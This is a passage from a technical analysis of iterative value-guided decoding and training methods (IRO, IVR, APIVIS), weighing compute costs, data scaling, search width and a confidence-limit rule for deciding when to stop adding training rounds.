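| Total | 450 | 1,124 | 1,348 | 30 | 42 |

IRO's answers in later rounds take a lot of compute because the search generates sixteen candidates and keeps one. With the compute needed for a second round of 8,192 answers, a developer could instead train the first value model on about 20,000 more unguided answers. IVR's guided sampling keeps every answer it generates, so a second-round answer takes only 40% more compute than a first-round one.

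Counting the compute used for generation could also reverse IVR's advantage over DPO. With one training pass for each method, the same rule gives about 240 billion operations per prompt and answer token for two rounds of IVR and 160 billion for DPO.

Running time isn't proportional to the number of operations. Liu and colleagues found that guiding every second token instead of every fourth took 1.5 times as long on summaries and 1.6 times as long on dialogue. Guiding every token caused a much larger slowdown. They chose an interval of two tokens for summaries and four for dialogue, partly to speed up data collection. In Liu and colleagues' separate APIVIS experiments, where value-guided search generated half of the training answers, training the 4-billion-parameter model took 20.1 hours, compared with 6.3 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of answers.

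Each round's training is done once, but the value model it adds to IRO has to run on every answer. With the 8B base model, the rule of thumb gives 480 billion operations per answer token for best-of-16, 704 billion for IRO with one value model and 1,152 billion with three. Three-round IRO therefore uses about as much computation as best-of-38. Zhang and colleagues matched the methods by the number of tokens the base model generated, which leaves out the value models' computation. With the 70B base model, the value models add relatively little, and three-round IRO needs only about 27% more computation than best-of-16.

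IVR's decoding cost stays the same from round to round if each value model replaces the last.

### More training data

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of answers used to train IRO's first value model and tested each version at three chunk lengths. The table gives length-controlled win rates against best-of-16 on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Chunk length | 1,024 answers | 2,048 answers | 4,096 answers | 8,192 answers |
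|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 48.61% | 51.26% | 56.45% | 59.9% |
| 32 tokens | 48.52% | 50.92% | 48.96% | 58.04% |
| 64 tokens | 53.64% | 54.63% | 53.52% | 56.21% |

With 16-token chunks, the win rate rose at every step, and the last doubling still added 3.5 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order of neighbouring cells is unreliable, but the total rise of 11.3 points is unlikely to be chance.

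Some of that rise comes from using a chunk length that suits large datasets. Long chunks worked best with 1,024 or 2,048 answers, and short chunks with 4,096 or 8,192. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a value model trained on few answers can't judge short pieces of text accurately. With the best chunk length for each dataset, the gain from eight times the data falls to 6.3 points. That is still more than the 1.6 points that rounds two and three added to the 8B model's win rate over best-of-16 on all 805 prompts, though the two tests used different sets of prompts.

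Liu and colleagues tested IVR on dialogue with one to five answers per prompt and a single round of training. The reward rose with each added answer, but while four answers gave a clear improvement, a fifth added little. The second round, with four guided answers per prompt, raised the reward by about 0.28.

This suggests that the second round did more than supply extra data, but the comparison isn't exactly matched. If the second value model had a warm start, it had learned from eight answers per prompt in total, so it should be compared with eight unguided answers, not five. When label noise causes the error, the error's variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so going from four to eight removes 2.5 times as much variance as going from four to five. If the fifth answer had added 0.05 to the reward, going from four to eight might have added about 0.13, less than half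 the second round's gain. If the second value model had a fresh start, it learned from no more answers than the first, so extra data can't explain its gain.

Extra rounds can also be useless when there are few labels. *LUCID* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a language model's judgements of reasoning steps. In its experiments with 1,000 or 10,000 labels, the first round removed over 99% of the error that the method could remove. With 200 labels, the gains were modest and noisy, and the second and third rounds slightly increased the error. The comparison with guided decoding is loose because the method doesn't generate new text in each round.

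### An equal-data control

To test whether guided answers are worth the extra compute, researchers could run the second round twice, starting from the same first value model and using the same prompts, number of answers and training settings. The first value model would guide the new answers in one run, and the base model would generate them without guidance in the other.

For IRO, both versions would end with two value models, so the unguided version would also benefit from extra training and from averaging two models' errors. Any advantage of the guided version would then come from its answers. For IVR, the fairest comparison is with a single value model trained on all the unguided answers, eight per prompt, because their labels all describe the same policy.

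The comparison should also match total computation. By the estimates above, the unguided version of IRO's second round could use 2.5 times as many answers for the same computation. Guided answers might give better results than an equal number of unguided answers, but worse results than this larger number. A second round would then work, but more first-round data would be a better use of the computation.

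TS-LLM reports the closest existing result. The average reward rose when guided search supplied a fifth of the training answers, but the model that scored finished answers had also changed.

### More search

IRO's results kept improving as Zhang and colleagues widened its search to as many as 36 candidates at each step, while best-of-N levelled off early and stayed well below it. The first value model fell behind at the larger budgets, but later rounds made up the difference. Comparing rounds at 16 candidates may therefore understate how much a later round helps in a wider search.

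A calculation shows why accuracy matters more in a wider search. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder picks the candidate with the highest estimate. The table shows how far that candidate's true value is above the average.

| Standard deviation of the value model's error | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 36 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
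| 1 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1.89 |

The more accurate model leads by 0.19 with four candidates and by about 0.4 with 36.

The same calculation can compare a second round with a wider search. If adding IRO's second value model cut the error from 1 to 0.5, sixteen candidates would give 1.58. The first model alone would reach 1.50 with 36 candidates and use 70% more computation per answer. The computation saved by using both models would offset that of training on 8,192 answers after the system had written about 14,000 answers of similar length. If the second model cut the error only to 0.9, sixteen candidates would give 1.31. With the same computation per answer, the system could search 21 candidates using the first model alone and reach 1.34, with no new training.

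Wider search can also lower accuracy. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, tested best-of-N on GSM8K with three language models and up to 512 stored answers per problem. The reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. In APIVIS, allowing search at up to ten points in a training answer instead of five raised the trained model's average accuracy from 39.2% to 40.0%, but allowing twenty gave 39.8%. Each APIVIS figure comes from one training run.

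Some changes to the search need almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues varied the chunk length from 4 to 512 tokens with IRO's first value model. Results improved at first as the chunks got longer, then declined towards those of best-of-16, which is equivalent to the search when one chunk holds the whole answer. They also tested the rule that stops duplicate candidates from filling the beam. A reward model rated IRO's answers above those from best-of-16 64% of the time with the rule and 56% without it. That test used only 200 prompts, but the difference is larger than any later round's gain in win rate on the full benchmark.

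### When to stop

A stopping rule has to compare the new round with the best alternative use of the same money, and it can't rely on the training reward to do so because that reward may rise while quality falls. Schweisthal and colleagues face a similar problem in choosing N for best-of-N. Their "Safe Improvement" rule estimates how much each N improves true quality over a single sample and calculates a lower confidence limit for each estimate. It picks the N with the highest limit, or a single sample if no limit is above zero. The limits account for the higher risk that an option looks better by chance when several are tested.

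A developer could adapt this to rounds as follows:

1. Tune the chunk length and number of candidates for the current value model on one set of prompts. If doubling its training data still helps, do that before starting another round.
2. Run the new round, and give the old system the same decoding budget. For the second round of IRO with the 8B model, that means 21 candidates instead of 16.
3. On prompts not used for tuning, have a held-out judge compare the two systems' answers in both orders.
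4. Keep the new round only if the lower confidence limit on its win rate is above 50% plus the smallest gain worth paying for. Otherwise, return to the old system and stop.

A developer who plans up to three such tests and wants at most a 5% chance overall of accepting a useless round can set the lower limit about 2.13 standard errors below the measured win rate. With 805 prompts, a round would then need to win about 53.8% of comparisons, even if any real gain, however small, were enough to justify the round.

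Small gains take far more prompts to detect. A developer needs about 900 prompts to have an 80% chance of accepting a round whose true win rate is 55%, and about 5,500 if the true win rate is 52%. A developer with fewer prompts will sometimes stop too early, but will usually lose only a small improvement.

The published IRO results allow only part of this test, because GPT-4 compared each round with best-of-16, not with the previous round. For the 8B model, the lower limits on the length-controlled win rates are about 51.7%, 52.0% and 53.3% in rounds one to three, so every round passes and the third ranks highest. For the 70B model, they are 49.7%, 52.0% and 51.9%. The first round narrowly fails, the second passes, and the third adds a value model without raising the limit. Best-of-16 used less computation than IRO in these comparisons, so IRO faced an easier test than the rule requires.

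The developer can make this comparison only after completing the round. The ranking check proposed in the APIVIS paper takes fewer resources and can be done beforehand, but it needs more than the 35 prompts used in that paper. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.37, too wide to show whether the value model was still useful.
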